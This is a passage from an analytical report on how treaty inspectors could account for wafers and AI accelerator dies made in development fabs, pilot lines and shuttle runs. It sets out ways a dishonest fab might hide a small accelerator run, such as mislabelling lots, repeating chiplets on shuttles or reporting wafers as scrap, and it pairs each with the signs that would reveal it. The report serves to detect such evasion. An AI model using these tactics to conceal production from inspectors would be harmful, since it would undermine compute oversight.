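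The fab chooses the codes and its own staff assign them. In Rastogi's account of D2, many people could be involved in creating the record of an experiment. An engineer designed the experiment and submitted a start request, with a table showing which wafers would get which treatment. A group called Integration decided which experiments would run and how many wafers each would get, then wrote the route, which the lot's owner signed. Another group entered the route in the fab's software, and a review committee checked the entry. Staff attached a product to the route, added any planned holds and started the wafers only after the committee approved it.

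The paperwork took between two days and a week, compared with about eight weeks to make a chip, and an engineer who wanted to change the experiment had to repeat it. This paperwork would be very useful to an inspector because it would show what the experiment was for, who approved it and how many wafers it was supposed to use. But every signature came from inside Intel, and D2 wanted fewer of them. Rastogi recommends cutting unnecessary signatures and letting engineers enter more of their own experiments, partly because some engineers were trying to get around the system.

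Fabs label machine time separately from lots, and the two labels can differ. In 2025 a reader at a mask factory wrote to FabTime's *Subscriber Discussion Forum* about an ongoing disagreement with the factory's process engineers, who logged experimental lots as productive time. The reader wondered whether these belonged under engineering time. FabTime's editor, Jennifer Robinson, answered that it depends on who is running the machine. Engineers running their own experiment are using engineering time, but if the production team runs a lot that engineers own, the time usually counts as productive. An industry standard, SEMI E10, defines these categories, but in practice FabTime uses whatever its customers enter.

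Two fabs running the same experiments could therefore report very different shares of engineering time. This is another weakness of the 30 per cent figure, and it would be a problem for any treaty rule that relied on a fab's existing totals.

### When development becomes production

Nothing physical changes when a development lot becomes an early production lot. *Influence of an R&D lot on productivity in semiconductor manufacturing* (2022) describes the last stage of product development as a test of new lots in the real mass-production environment. By then a development wafer can go through the same machines, with the same masks, as a wafer for sale and come out with the same chips.

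Rastogi divides D2's experiments into three phases. Engineers set the basic parameters during process development, then prepare the process for large volumes during characterisation and improvement. The last phase, sustainment, covers experiments on lots already in production, so the same wafer could be used for both a product and an experiment. All three phases were going on in the same building at D2.

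Manda and Uzsoy model the move from development to production as gradual, with no boundary between the two. In their model, a new product interrupts the machine once every 10 lots on average, and a mature one once every 50. Each completed lot moves the new product a little closer to that mature rate, and an engineering lot has the same effect as 10 or 40 production lots, depending on the scenario. Demand shifts from the old product to the new one over about a year.

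Companies draw the line between engineering and production themselves, usually at qualification, when they decide a product or process has passed its tests. The Samsung slides set the target speed for each new chip by the number of months since qualification, so Samsung must have had a date for it. But a lot can start before that date and finish after it. The company might then change the lot's owner code partway through the route, or leave the old code in place and sell the chips anyway. An inspector would need the code's history, including the date of each change and who made it, because the latest entry alone could make a former engineering lot look as if it had been production from the start.

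### A ledger for 25 wafers

Suppose engineers start a full-flow lot of 25 wafers with H100 masks. They cut up four to look at the layers under a microscope and put nine on hold midway while they study the results. An operator scraps two after a handling accident, and the other ten finish.

A plain account of starts and outs shows 25 wafers in and 10 out, with 15 unexplained. At 28 good dies per wafer, those 15 could hold 420 H100s, about 26 times what the November 2025 draft agreement lets anyone keep in an undeclared group. An account of each wafer's fate has no gap:

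| Fate | Wafers | Possible good dies | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 10 | 280 | The wafers or their dies, and the test results |
| On hold | 9 | 252 if they finish | The wafers on the shelf and the steps completed |
| Cut up | 4 | Few or none | The pieces and the microscope images |
| Scrapped | 2 | None if broken early | The remains and the scrap record |
| Total | 25 | | |

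A development lot may well yield fewer than 28 good dies per wafer. In the general wafer account, the 25 wafers started equal the sum of 10 finished, 6 scrapped (including the four that the engineers cut up) and 9 still in process.

The account of the first lot can't be closed while nine of its wafers are on hold. Suppose that two months later the engineers release them, merge them with 14 wafers from another experiment and finish all 23 under the second lot's number. An account by lot number would then show 23 wafers coming out of a lot that had only 14, and would still list nine on hold in the first lot, even though they had left it. But fabs commonly mark each wafer with its own number, and an inspector who followed those numbers would see nine wafers move from "on hold" to "finished". The original 25 would then be 19 finished, 4 cut up and 2 scrapped, with up to 532 good dies to account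 for instead of 280.

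## What do pilot lines and development fabs make, and what do their records show?

Some fabs exist mainly to develop processes, so they routinely run experiments. Governments pay for much of the equipment on public research lines, such as NanoIC in Belgium. The largest chipmakers have their own development fabs, which may also make chips for sale. A new company can start with a pilot line and expand it into a factory, as Rapidus is trying to do in Japan.

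Owners of pilot lines and development fabs publish far more about the technology than about how many wafers they process. In the table, "2 nm" is the name of a process generation, not the size of any part of a chip.

| Line | Process generation | Wafer capacity | Outside users | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoIC, at imec in Belgium | 2 nm and beyond | None announced | Companies, start-ups and universities | Open since February |
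| CEA-Leti, in France | Many processes, more than one wafer size | Not public; about 2,500 lots in process | Projects, to order | Running |
| Development fabs of Intel, TSMC and Samsung | About 2 nm | Not public | Customers trying out designs | TSMC makes 2 nm chips in volume elsewhere |
| Rapidus, in Japan | 2 nm | 6,000 wafers a month planned for the start of production | Early customers with a preliminary design kit | Pilot line running, nothing in commercial production |

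### Public research lines

The NanoIC pilot line belongs to imec, a research institute in Leuven. The European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026) puts the total investment at €2.5 billion, more than half of it public money. The line has the most advanced type of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Researchers and companies can test designs, equipment and processes there at what the Commission calls "near-industrial scale", but it doesn't say how many wafers that means.

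The EU's research database, CORDIS, describes NanoIC in *Pioneering Europe’s semiconductor future* as a line for 300 mm wafers that will develop several future generations of transistor, new kinds of memory and new ways to join dies. The work should reach technology readiness levels 3 to 6, from a proof of concept in the laboratory to a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Most of the output will therefore probably be test structures and prototype components, with few complete processors.

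Outside users get access through process design kits, the rules and models that a designer needs to draw a chip for a particular process. Some of NanoIC's kits are for exploring future processes on a computer. Others, according to imec's *NanoIC pilot line*, are for prototyping new components on top of wafers from commercial foundries, or embedded in their layers. A wafer of this sort can arrive in Leuven with its transistors already in place. The research line never started it, so a wafer account needs two more terms:

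> wafers started + wafers received = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers sent out unfinished + change in wafers still in process

Suppose a line starts 500 wafers in a month and receives 200 from a foundry. It finishes 300, scraps 150, sends 100 to a partner for further work and ends the month with 150 more in process than before. The inputs and the wafers accounted for both total 700. Counting only starts would leave the inputs 200 wafers short.

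The foundry's account also has to show 200 wafers leaving. Otherwise the foundry could ship wafers of nearly complete AI dies as unfinished material, and the line that added the last layers of wiring would report no wafer starts. Inspectors would have to match the two accounts wafer by wafer. NanoIC has partners in France, Germany, Finland, Romania and Ireland, and any wafers moved between them would need the same check.

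### What CEA-Leti's records contain

CEA-Leti, a research institute in Grenoble, France, is one of those partners. Loriferne, Berthoux and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of a Semiconductor Manufacturing Research and Development Cleanroom*, built a computer model of its cleanroom from the institute's records, including four years of data on its machines. The model closely matched the number of processing steps the cleanroom completed each day in early 2025. The published graph has no numbers on its vertical axis because the institute considers them confidential.

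CEA-Leti has about 2,500 lots in process at any time. They contain between 2,500 wafers, if every lot is a single wafer, and 62,500, if every lot has 25. The model fab, which starts 40,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish them, would have about 4,800 full lots in process. An inspector at CEA-Leti would have about half as many lots to check as at a large commercial fab, although the lots probably hold far fewer wafers. Applying Little's law would require a typical time in process, which is hard to set when lots differ so much.

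The lots belong to hundreds of different products. With 500 products, for example, there would be five lots of each. Most products never build up the loss history an inspector would need to judge new scrap. Once a lot is ready for industrial production, its development is usually complete and the work leaves the institute.

At CEA-Leti, engineers may add or replace steps while a lot is in process, so the length of its remaining route is unknown. In a production fab, a lot that has completed 700 of 1,000 steps has 300 left. Changing routes make any declaration made at wafer start unreliable, because an engineer could honestly declare a partial-flow lot, get a promising result and continue it to working chips. An inspector would need every version of the route, with the date of each change, and might still have to examine the wafer to see which layers it has.

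Engineers also write many recipes by hand. A recipe is the set of instructions a machine follows at one step, including the temperature, gases and time. In a production fab, the manufacturing execution system enforces fixed recipes, so an unapproved one would stand out. At CEA-Leti, some steps are too new to have a recipe in the system, and staff rely on experience to decide which machine and recipe suit a lot. For these steps, the step's name is weak evidence of what was done to the wafer. The machine's log of its settings would be better evidence, if inspectors could read it.

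The most serious gap in the records concerns wafers that temporarily leave their lot. Engineers often take a few wafers out to test a difficult step before they risk the rest. Loriferne and colleagues call these groups son lots. The software does not always track them separately, and sometimes it counts the test as part of the parent lot's time at a step. If three wafers leave a lot of 25, the record may show 25 wafers waiting in one place for two days while three of them are on another machine. If one of the three breaks or disappears, the total stays at 25 until somebody corrects it.

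In the simulation, the parent lot cannot start its next step until its son lots are done. If the cleanroom works the same way, counting the wafers when they rejoin should reveal such an error within one step. Engineers also split lots permanently to try two routes. Those wafers are easier to follow, as long as both new lots keep a link to the original.

CEA-Leti's machine records look more useful to an inspector than its lot records. CEA-Leti tracks when machines fail and how long repairs take, and with this information the new model reproduced the cleanroom's daily activity. An inspectorate could use a similar model to check whether the declared lots explain how much the machines have run. But it should not simply accept a fab's own planning model. CEA-Leti's current model consistently gives fewer steps a day than the cleanroom performs, so an inspector who relied on it would underestimate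 what the line can make.

### A development fab that sold processors

Intel, TSMC and Samsung seem to publish no wafer counts for their development fabs, though their current technology is better known. All three have adopted gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. According to heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*, Samsung did so with its 3 nm generation, TSMC with 2 nm and Intel with its 18A process.

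The most detailed account of a company development fab is Rastogi's 1999 thesis on D2, the smaller of Intel's two development sites. D2 used a 0.25-micron process on 200 mm wafers. Its official job was to take new processes from early development to large volumes, but 75 per cent of its staff had worked on production the year before. The Pentium II and the two generations of flash memory under development could share a line because Intel had designed all three processes for the same equipment. Experimental wafers were capped, but engineers could get around the cap by putting lots on hold.

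Intel had good reasons to mix development and production at D2. Engineers wanted to develop each process under production conditions because other fabs would have to run it. Intel also compared its fabs by cost per wafer, and D2 could lower its cost by starting more wafers. A rule that exempted any fab labeled a development fab would have exempted D2, even though it was making Pentium IIs.

Rastogi used about six months of D2's data to simulate the lithography machines that printed the most critical layers. The inputs include how often each kind of lot arrived and how many wafers it held, which is enough to calculate each kind's share of the wafers:

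| Work | Average wafers per arriving lot | Share of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Early process development | 11 | 2 per cent |
| Preparing a process for large volumes | 16 | 4 per cent |
| Experiments on a product already in production | 19 | 9 per cent |
| Ordinary production | 22 | 85 per cent |

Experiments made up about 15 per cent of the wafers, the same share as in the hypothetical production fab. If D2 had counted experiments on existing products as production, the share would have fallen to about 6 per cent without any change in the work. The figures exclude wafers that only tested the machines, and they are based on arrivals at lithography rather than wafer starts. A single wafer sent ahead of its lot counts as a lot of one, which is much of the reason the average lot size for experiments is low. Even so, a fifth of the arrivals in early process development were full lots of 25, so an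 inspector at D2 could not have treated a full experimental lot as suspicious.

### Rapidus between pilot line and factory

Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Chitose, Hokkaido. The company started its pilot line in April 2025. Chiang and Wang report in *Rapidus showcases 2nm chip prototypes, eying 2027 mass production* that the first prototypes passed initial tests that July. Rapidus then gave early customers a preliminary design kit and set up a way for them to make prototypes, according to a company release on the trade site Design & Reuse.

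*Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Rapidus had an EUV machine running and about 60 potential customers, but no firm order for large volumes. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* describes a finished building with production equipment installed and wafers moving through the line to characterise transistors. The pilot line is in this building, so wafers will not have to move to another site when production begins.

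Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* cites a business plan that Rapidus submitted to Japan's industry ministry, under which production would begin at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. The starting figure is also the number of engineering starts in the model fab. At the early yields of a new process, 6,000 wafers covered in H100-size dies would hold between about 6,500 and 48,000 good ones, depending on how defects cluster and how many the design tolerates. Tom's Hardware adds that at 6,000 wafers a month, Rapidus could treat a modest yield shortfall as part of development. An inspector would then find it hard to tell whether a shortfall came from poor yield or from missing dies.

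Rapidus's 2nm process was not ready for AI accelerators in late 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, writes that the company has working transistors but is having much more trouble combining them into memory cells. SRAM is the fast memory on the processor die. AI accelerators use a great deal of it, so a line that cannot make working SRAM can run hundreds of wafers through every step without producing a usable accelerator.

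On 3 December, Rapidus postponed production of some of its chips. 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Reuters, says that some will go into production by March 2028 and others in the following financial year or later. A spokesperson blamed the rising demands of potential customers as AI advances. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which relays the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says that Rapidus is preparing one design kit for uses such as cars and robots and another for AI data centres, and that only the AI data centre kit is late. It also says that memory cells are behind schedule and that yields will take time to improve even after production starts.

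If Rapidus keeps to this schedule, its fab will be a factory for car chips and a development line for AI chips at the same time. A treaty that counted chips only once each product entered volume production would count the car chips first, although it was meant to control the AI chips. The AI chips might go uncounted for only a few more months, or for much longer if Rapidus postpones them again. Starting the count for the whole fab on a single date would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the date. According to heise, Rapidus may also sell small batches before volume production, and it initially wants customers who need custom chips in small quantities.

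Many fabs clean or heat dozens of wafers together, but Rapidus (2025) says that it processes wafers one at a time throughout the stages that form the circuits. This should help with accounting, because Rapidus could keep a separate record for each wafer at each of these steps and avoid much of the confusion that son lots cause at CEA-Leti. Outsiders might not be able to see the records, however. *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a spokesperson described the company's research and development details as confidential.

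### What limits the output of a research line

Research lines are slow. CEA-Leti often has only one or very few machines of each type, so a breakdown can stop every lot that needs that type. Its machines also spend more time out of action than those in production fabs, partly because engineers keep reconfiguring them. Some can take only one size of wafer at a time, and changing the size requires maintenance and new tests. Most steps need support from an engineer, and lots wait while engineers study the last result.

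Even so, a slow line can make enough chips to matter. In Rastogi's model of D2, a full lot of early-development wafers occupied a lithography machine for about 108 minutes, compared with 93 for a production lot. That is about 14 wafers an hour. Suppose a research line has one lithography machine that works at this speed for half of each day, and each wafer needs 60 passes through it. The line could finish 84 wafers a month:

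> 14 wafers an hour × 12 hours × 30 days ÷ 60 passes = 84 wafers

At a mature yield of 28 good dies per wafer, these wafers would hold about 2,350 H100s. At the yields of a new process, they would hold between 90 and 670. The calculation assumes that the machine runs at the speed of a 1998 model, loses no time to changeovers and makes only the covert chips. A real research line would have to divide its machine's time among many projects, but the machine would probably be faster.

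Low yield limits output more than low speed does, but it does not rule out every violation. Even at the early yields of a new process, one lot would produce about 27 good H100-size dies, which exceeds the November 2025 draft agreement's limit for an undeclared group. Making a thousand good dies would take about 37 lots if any defect ruined a die, or five if the design tolerated many defects. Thirty-seven lots is only about 1.5 per cent of the number in process at CEA-Leti. However, processing more wafers will not help a line that cannot yet make working memory cells.

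These lines already have other things whose absence might stop a covert project elsewhere. NanoIC and Rapidus both have EUV lithography. Research lines employ people who are used to running unfamiliar steps and fixing the problems that follow, and those people would be much harder to find than a spare machine. The lines can also take a wafer through the whole process when a project needs working chips.

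Rapidus is also adding advanced packaging and chip analysis alongside its pilot line in the Chitose area, as Wang (2026) describes in *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis*. This would shorten the trip from fab to packaging, during which inspectors could intercept a die, although high-bandwidth memory would still have to come from another company.

### Chinese lines and American export controls

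Very little reliable information seems to be public about the lines where Chinese companies develop advanced processes. Most of what is known comes from disputes over American export controls, which limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. These controls are the closest thing now in force to a rule about which fabs count.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes several overlapping tests for whether a control applies. Some controls apply to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Others apply to all of China but only to certain equipment or levels of technology, and some depend on the buyer's intended use. The department can also single out individual sites. In September 2025 it announced that specific Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China would lose a standing permission to import controlled equipment.

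A development line is therefore not exempt from export controls merely because it sells nothing, but it may escape them if it belongs to a company that is not on the Entity List. The list covers only the parts of a firm that it names. Some experts say that Huawei had its Ascend AI chips made at Chinese fabs that the Commerce Department had been told about but had not listed. The Congressional Research Service says that other companies linked to Huawei are also unlisted and face looser controls than Huawei. Changxin Memory Technologies, another unlisted company, reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell below a 2022 threshold. American officials have also had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China, so they can't easily check what a fab does with its machines.

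The regulations define "development" as all stages before serial production, including pilot production schemes, and define "production" separately. Whether a control treats the two kinds of facility alike depends on which of these terms it uses. A control on production alone could miss a pure pilot line, but it would have covered D2, which made Pentium IIs on the same machines it used for experiments.

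## Can a shared shuttle run carry AI accelerators?

A shuttle run can't sensibly carry accelerators as big as the H100, because one H100 die fills nearly all the area that a lithography machine can print at once. It could carry chiplets, which are smaller dies that a packaging company joins into one processor. An order of 200 large chiplets might hold as much working silicon as 22 H100s, and the November 2025 draft agreement allows an undeclared group only 16.

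Shuttle wafers are also hard to account for. An engineering lot usually belongs to one company, but a shuttle wafer can carry the designs of twenty or more customers who never see each other's work.

### From booking to delivery

Shuttles run to a timetable, whereas engineers request engineering lots at short notice. TSMC's *CyberShuttle* page lists up to 10 runs a month, on processes from 0.5 microns down to 2 nm. Small customers can book through a broker, which buys space from the foundry and handles the paperwork. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) gives the deadlines at one such broker, which serves universities and companies. For the 7 nm run in April 2026, customers had to reserve a place by 23 December and send a signed order by 6 February. A trial version of the design was due on 11 March and the final version on 5 April. Tape-out, the release of the finished data for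 mask making, followed on 7 April, with delivery expected around 6 August.

When booking a run, the customer gives the process, the design's area and the number of dies wanted. The Japanese foundry USJC signs confidentiality agreements with customers before it releases the files they need to design a chip. Several foundries that work with Europractice also ask for an export-control form. GlobalFoundries' *GlobalShuttle multi-project wafer program* starts a run only once there is enough demand, so a date on the timetable doesn't prove that a run took place.

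The customer then submits the layout, and the broker or foundry checks it against the design rules. The rules cover whether the process can make the shapes, so a block of AI circuitry passes as easily as a student's radio circuit. One submission can contain several chips. Europractice tells TSMC customers to put all their designs in a single file and mark the lines between them if the designs differ.

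Next the foundry merges the submissions into one pattern. Tower Semiconductor fits up to 16 tiles, each 5 mm square, into one exposure and keeps some for its own research and process monitoring, according to its *Multi-Project Wafer (MPW) Shuttle Program*. *Enhanced Design Flow and Optimizations for Multi-Project Wafers* reports that tens of designs can share a mask set. A mask maker turns the merged pattern into masks, and the lithography machine prints it across the wafer, one exposure field at a time. A 300 mm wafer holds about 59 complete fields of the largest size, so a design that appears once in the pattern appears about 59 times on the wafer.

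Dicing a shared wafer is more complicated than dicing an ordinary one. The saw cuts straight across the wafer, so if the designs have different sizes, the cut that frees one customer's die may go through another's. The foundry may therefore cut some wafers for one group of customers and some for another, and many finished dies are destroyed in the process.

| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
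| Booking | Customer, process, area and number of dies | Broker and foundry, though the foundry's copy may name only the broker |
| Submission | Layout file and rule checks | Customer, broker and foundry |
| Merging | Map of whose design is where | Foundry, and the broker for any block it has divided |
| Mask making | Full pattern of every layer | Mask maker and foundry |
| Exposure and processing | Number of wafers and the history of each | Foundry |
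| Dicing | Cutting plan, and dies cut through or left over | Foundry or a dicing contractor |
| Delivery | Dies shipped and where they went | Foundry, broker and customer |

The foundry has the most complete set. The mask maker, which may be part of the foundry, has the whole pattern but doesn't need the customers' names. Each customer knows only about its own design.

### The size of a shuttle order

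Europractice's January schedule lists 42 TSMC runs for 2026. Of these, 35 are at 22 nm or older, six are at 16 nm, and one is at 7 nm, with a second 7 nm run to follow. Most orders are small. In 2023, customers submitted 813 designs through Europractice, and TSMC made most of them.

The standard shipment dates assume an order of fewer than 200 dies, and larger orders may take one to three weeks longer. USJC's blocks are about 4 mm square, and it delivers 60 dies per wafer, roughly one from each exposure field. Muse Semiconductor, an American broker that works only with TSMC, supplies 100 dies from 300 mm wafers. Tower's standard fee covers about 60 tiles from several wafers.

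Shuttles use so few wafers that leaving them out of a wafer account would hardly change the total. TSMC (2000) described a shuttle lot as up to 20 wafers. If that is still the maximum, ten shuttles a month would need up to 200 wafers, or about 0.1 per cent of the 192,000 a month that TSMC ships from its 5-nanometre family alone.

### Why an H100 leaves no room to share

The usual exposure limit of 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², also applies to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, an EUV machine for volume production at 5 and 3 nm. An H100 die takes up 814 mm², which leaves 44 mm², or about 5 per cent of the field. If the die used the full 26 mm width, it would be 31.3 mm long and leave a strip 1.7 mm wide, some of which would be lost in sawing. A row of very small test chips might fit in that strip, but not even one of USJC's 4 mm blocks. Anyone who looked at the pattern on such a "shuttle" wafer would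 see that it was a wafer of H100s.

ASML's newest machines print finer detail than earlier machines but have a field half the size, about 429 mm², so an H100-size die would not fit in one exposure. TechSpot reports that ASML plans larger masks for these machines, which would let them print the biggest accelerator dies.

Price is another obstacle, at least for an honest customer. Europractice's standard rate for GlobalFoundries' 28 nm process is €12,430 per mm², so a 90 mm² design would cost about €1.1 million. Wong and Omid-Zohoor (2026), in *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle*, put a full mask set for TSMC's 28 nm process at more than $1.1 million. At around that size, sharing a run stops saving money. But a foundry running its own covert project wouldn't pay list prices.

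### Comparing shuttles by area

Silicon area gives a rough idea of how much computing power an order could hold. USJC's 55 nm blocks measure 4.07 mm on each side, for an area of 16.6 mm². Sixty of them total 994 mm², the area of 1.2 H100 dies. An order of 200 dies of 100 mm² each totals 20,000 mm², the area of about 25 H100 dies.

The area comparison holds only within one process generation. The H100's predecessor, the A100, is slightly larger at 826 mm², according to NVIDIA, yet the H100 performs 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations. TSMC made the A100 on a 7 nm process and the H100 on a 4 nm one, according to Readly (2024). USJC's 55 nm process is much older than either, so its 60 blocks would deliver far less computing power than 1.2 H100s. For newer chips, the comparison understates performance. At the density of NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin, the 20,000 mm² would count as about 105 H100-equivalents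 under the draft agreement's formula.

Even within a generation, one chip may use most of its area for arithmetic while another of equal size uses most of its area for memory or radio circuits. A large area is therefore a reason for an inspector to examine the layout, while a small one is good evidence that there is little to find.

### Accelerators made of chiplets

The exposure limit applies to each die, not to the finished processor. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reports that AI chips are moving fully to chiplets because single dies can no longer meet demand for computing power. Geometrically, a shuttle could carry one chiplet in each exposure field beside other customers' designs.

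Suppose a chiplet is 10 mm square and made on the same process as the H100. At 0.1 defects per cm², about 90 per cent of the dies would work, so an order of 200 would give 181 good ones, with the same total area as 22 H100s. Four wafers would be enough for the order. A single order of about this size is routine in Europractice's timetable, although the dies are unusually large for a shuttle. Most blocks on offer are 4 or 5 mm square. GlobalFoundries accepts edges up to 11 mm on several of its older processes, and Tower sells larger tiles for an extra fee.

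A larger project would soon be too big for the shuttle. Matching 1,000 H100s would take about 9,000 of these chiplets, or about 150 wafers at one chiplet per field. Making the 1,000 H100s themselves takes 36 wafers if each is filled with H100s. The chiplets would also need packaging and memory, and perhaps other dies to connect them.

A covert project might get more out of a shuttle by using it for tests. TSMC says customers use shuttles to check that parts of a circuit work before they commit to a full design. TrendForce described companies that design custom chips as eager to join TSMC's 2 nm shuttle, even before it was clear which of them would order a full 2 nm chip. The project could test a new arithmetic block or memory connection on a few dozen small dies, then make the accelerators on other wafers with an ordinary mask set.

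### Extra wafers from the same masks

Once a mask set exists, the fab can print more wafers from it. Muse takes orders for extra dies up to six months after the first shipment. The minimum order after tape-out is three times the usual quantity, or 300 dies at 65 nm. If a shuttle carried one 10 mm chiplet per field and the fab ran 20 wafers, the run would produce about 1,070 good chiplets, with a combined area equal to that of 131 H100s.

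Some sellers limit how many chips a customer can get from a shuttle run. Customers who use X-FAB, a foundry for older processes, through Europractice can normally buy at most 50 dies beyond the 50 included. X-FAB's *Flexible prototyping solutions to make your ideas come alive in silicon* also rules out volume production with shuttle masks. These terms restrict customers but not the foundry, and a treaty has to account for the possibility that the foundry is colluding with the customer.

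A fab could also put the same chiplet in the pattern several times. Six dies of 10 by 10 mm fit in one field, so each wafer would carry about 354 of the chiplets instead of 59. The 9,000 chiplets that match 1,000 H100s would then need 26 wafers, roughly one lot. If the six places were booked under six customers' names, the booking records would look like those of a normal shuttle, but the merged pattern would show the same design six times.

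### Several layers on one plate

Some foundries offer a different way to save on masks, called a multi-layer mask. One plate carries four layers of the same design, one in each quarter, and the lithography machine uses a different quarter for each layer. *Cost-driven mask strategies considering parametric yield, defectivity, and production volume* (Jeong, Kahng and Progler, 2011) compares this arrangement with the usual one, in which a plate holds many copies of a single layer.

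Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* page says the method cuts mask costs by about 60 per cent. The run is for one customer, can start on any date and yields a few wafers with a few hundred prototypes. Europractice prefers it to a shuttle when the chip is large or the customer wants more copies.

An H100 doesn't fit on such a plate either, since a quarter of the largest field is 13 by 16.5 mm, or about 214 mm². But a chiplet of that size would be worth making. A wafer would hold 284 of them by the usual formula, and about 229 would work at 0.1 defects per cm². The working chiplets would have the combined area of about 60 H100s, compared with the 28 good dies on a wafer of H100s, because each defect ruins a smaller piece of silicon. One wafer would therefore yield nearly four times the draft agreement's limit, and "a few wafers" is the standard delivery. Each wafer would need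 more time on the lithography machine, which would have to make about four times as many exposures per layer as with a full field.

Foundries have different rules on what customers may do with these masks afterwards. Europractice allows low-volume production under certain conditions, while X-FAB forbids volume production. Electronic Design's *TSMC Announces Multi-layer Mask Service* reported that TSMC's service, launched in 2007 at 90 to 65 nm, was suitable for prototypes or small production runs. Europractice now lists multi-layer runs at four foundries, not including TSMC. For AI chips, what a foundry could do in-house is more of a concern than what it sells, because the layout technique does not require an old process.

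A treaty should count a multi-layer run as an engineering lot, because the run has a single owner and can fill whole wafers with one design. However, X-FAB offers a hybrid, which it calls a pizza mask, with a shuttle inside a multi-layer set. A ledger with separate boxes for "shuttle" and "multi-layer" would need to allow both to be ticked for the same run.

### One wafer start, many owners

A block on a shuttle can itself be divided among several owners. Europractice buys a standard block on some shuttles and resells it in smaller pieces, mainly for educational designs. The pieces on the April 2026 run at 16 nm have the same foundry reference, TMWB79, as Europractice's ordinary places on that run. Their owners had to send final designs by 24 March, 12 days before the other customers. Muse pools customers in the same way, for designs as small as 1 mm². TSMC knows who they are, because each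 signs a three-way confidentiality agreement with TSMC and Muse, but the record of who owns which part of the block originates with the broker. An inspector would therefore need the broker's files as well as the foundry's, and brokers can be sold, as Muse was to GS Microelectronics.

Deliveries also don't match what the fab printed. A customer who orders 100 dies needs at least two wafers, which together carry about 118 if the design appears once per field. The other 18 might be kept for a repeat order or thrown away. For some of its own runs, imec warns that it may ship more chips than the customer ordered.

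A treaty could record a shuttle run by wafer, by design or by delivered die. Suppose a run has four wafers and 24 designs, with each design appearing once per field and 100 dies ordered of each.

| Entry | Number of entries | What it tells an inspector | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wafer | 4 | Whether any wafer is missing | What is on it and who received the dies |
| By design | 24 | Each design's owner, size and layout | How many copies exist |
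| By delivered die | 2,400 | Where each shipped chip went | 3,264 dies that nobody ordered |

The wafer entry is cheap and fits the general wafer account, but it treats a wafer of student projects and a wafer of chiplets as the same thing. Counting delivered dies takes a hundred times as many entries as counting designs and still misses more than half the dies on the wafers. The design entry is the most useful of the three if it also records how often each design appears in the pattern, because the inspector can then work out the largest possible number of copies:

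> most dies of one design = wafers printed × fields per wafer × copies per field

In the example, that is 4 × 59 × 1 = 236 dies. If the design is 4 mm on a side, all 236 together have the area of fewer than five H100s, and on an H100-generation process the inspector could reasonably stop there. This is the basis for any exemption for small designs. If the design is 10 mm on a side, the dies have the area of 29 H100s, and the inspector would have reason to ask where each one went. The number of wafers has to cover the whole life of the mask set, because otherwise a repeat order six months later would look like a new run with its own small total.

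Confidentiality complicates even the design entry. Muse will supply a whole wafer, but only after removing the other customers' designs. Wong and Omid-Zohoor describe the opposite arrangement at the Northwest AI Hub, an American programme that runs a private 28 nm shuttle at TSMC for 20 to 25 projects. Its users add their own materials on top of the finished circuits, so they receive complete wafers with everyone's dies intact, and each must accept that its design shares a mask with the others. An account that credited dies to the designs' owners would be wrong for all of these wafers, so it would have to record who holds each wafer instead. The hub also forbids taking its silicon out of the United States, so a foreign inspector could examine a die there but couldn't take one home to a laboratory.

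## How could research work hide a small accelerator run, and what would reveal it?

A dishonest fab can declare every wafer it starts and finishes, keep the wafer account balanced, and lie only about what the wafers were for or what became of them. It could label product as an experiment, make more samples than a test needs, report finished wafers as scrap, or use a pilot line to supply chips. Honest fabs do things that look much like each of these, so an inspector needs to know the innocent explanations as well as the signs of cheating.

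### Product labelled as an experiment

An experiment normally changes something, so there should be a plan for which wafers get which treatment, like the tables engineers submitted at Intel's D2 fab, followed by measurements and a decision based on them. Lots tend to split, stop or lose wafers, and many never go through the whole process.

Several identical full-flow lots in a row would not fit this pattern, especially if all 25 wafers in each lot got the same recipe at every step. A complete mask set for a large die would be another reason to look closer, because an engineer studying one etch step can usually learn enough from small test structures. Electrical testing might also take unusually long, because finding the working chips requires testing every die, while comparing two etches requires only a sample from each wafer.

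Reliability qualification can produce all of these signs. Before a company sells a chip, it exposes many identical samples to heat, humidity and high voltage and counts the failures. Suppose it wants to be 90 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its chips would fail a particular test. If failures are independent, 230 chips must all pass, because 0.99^230 is just under 10 per cent. Four such tests on separate chips would take 920 H100s, or 33 wafers at 28 good dies each. The company would want them from several lots, in case the lots differ, and would freeze the recipe first, because there is little point in qualifying a process that is about to change.

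An honest qualification could make nearly enough chips for the 1,000-accelerator cluster that inspectors might be looking for, but it leaves different traces. There should be a test plan from before the lots started, records of hours in the test chambers, some failed chips and a report. Many of the samples will be worn out. A company would normally qualify a chip once and repeat the work only after a change, so a third qualification of an unchanged H100 would need explaining.

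An old product's mask set is weak evidence by itself, because fabs also experiment on products already in production, using the ordinary masks.

### More samples than a test needs

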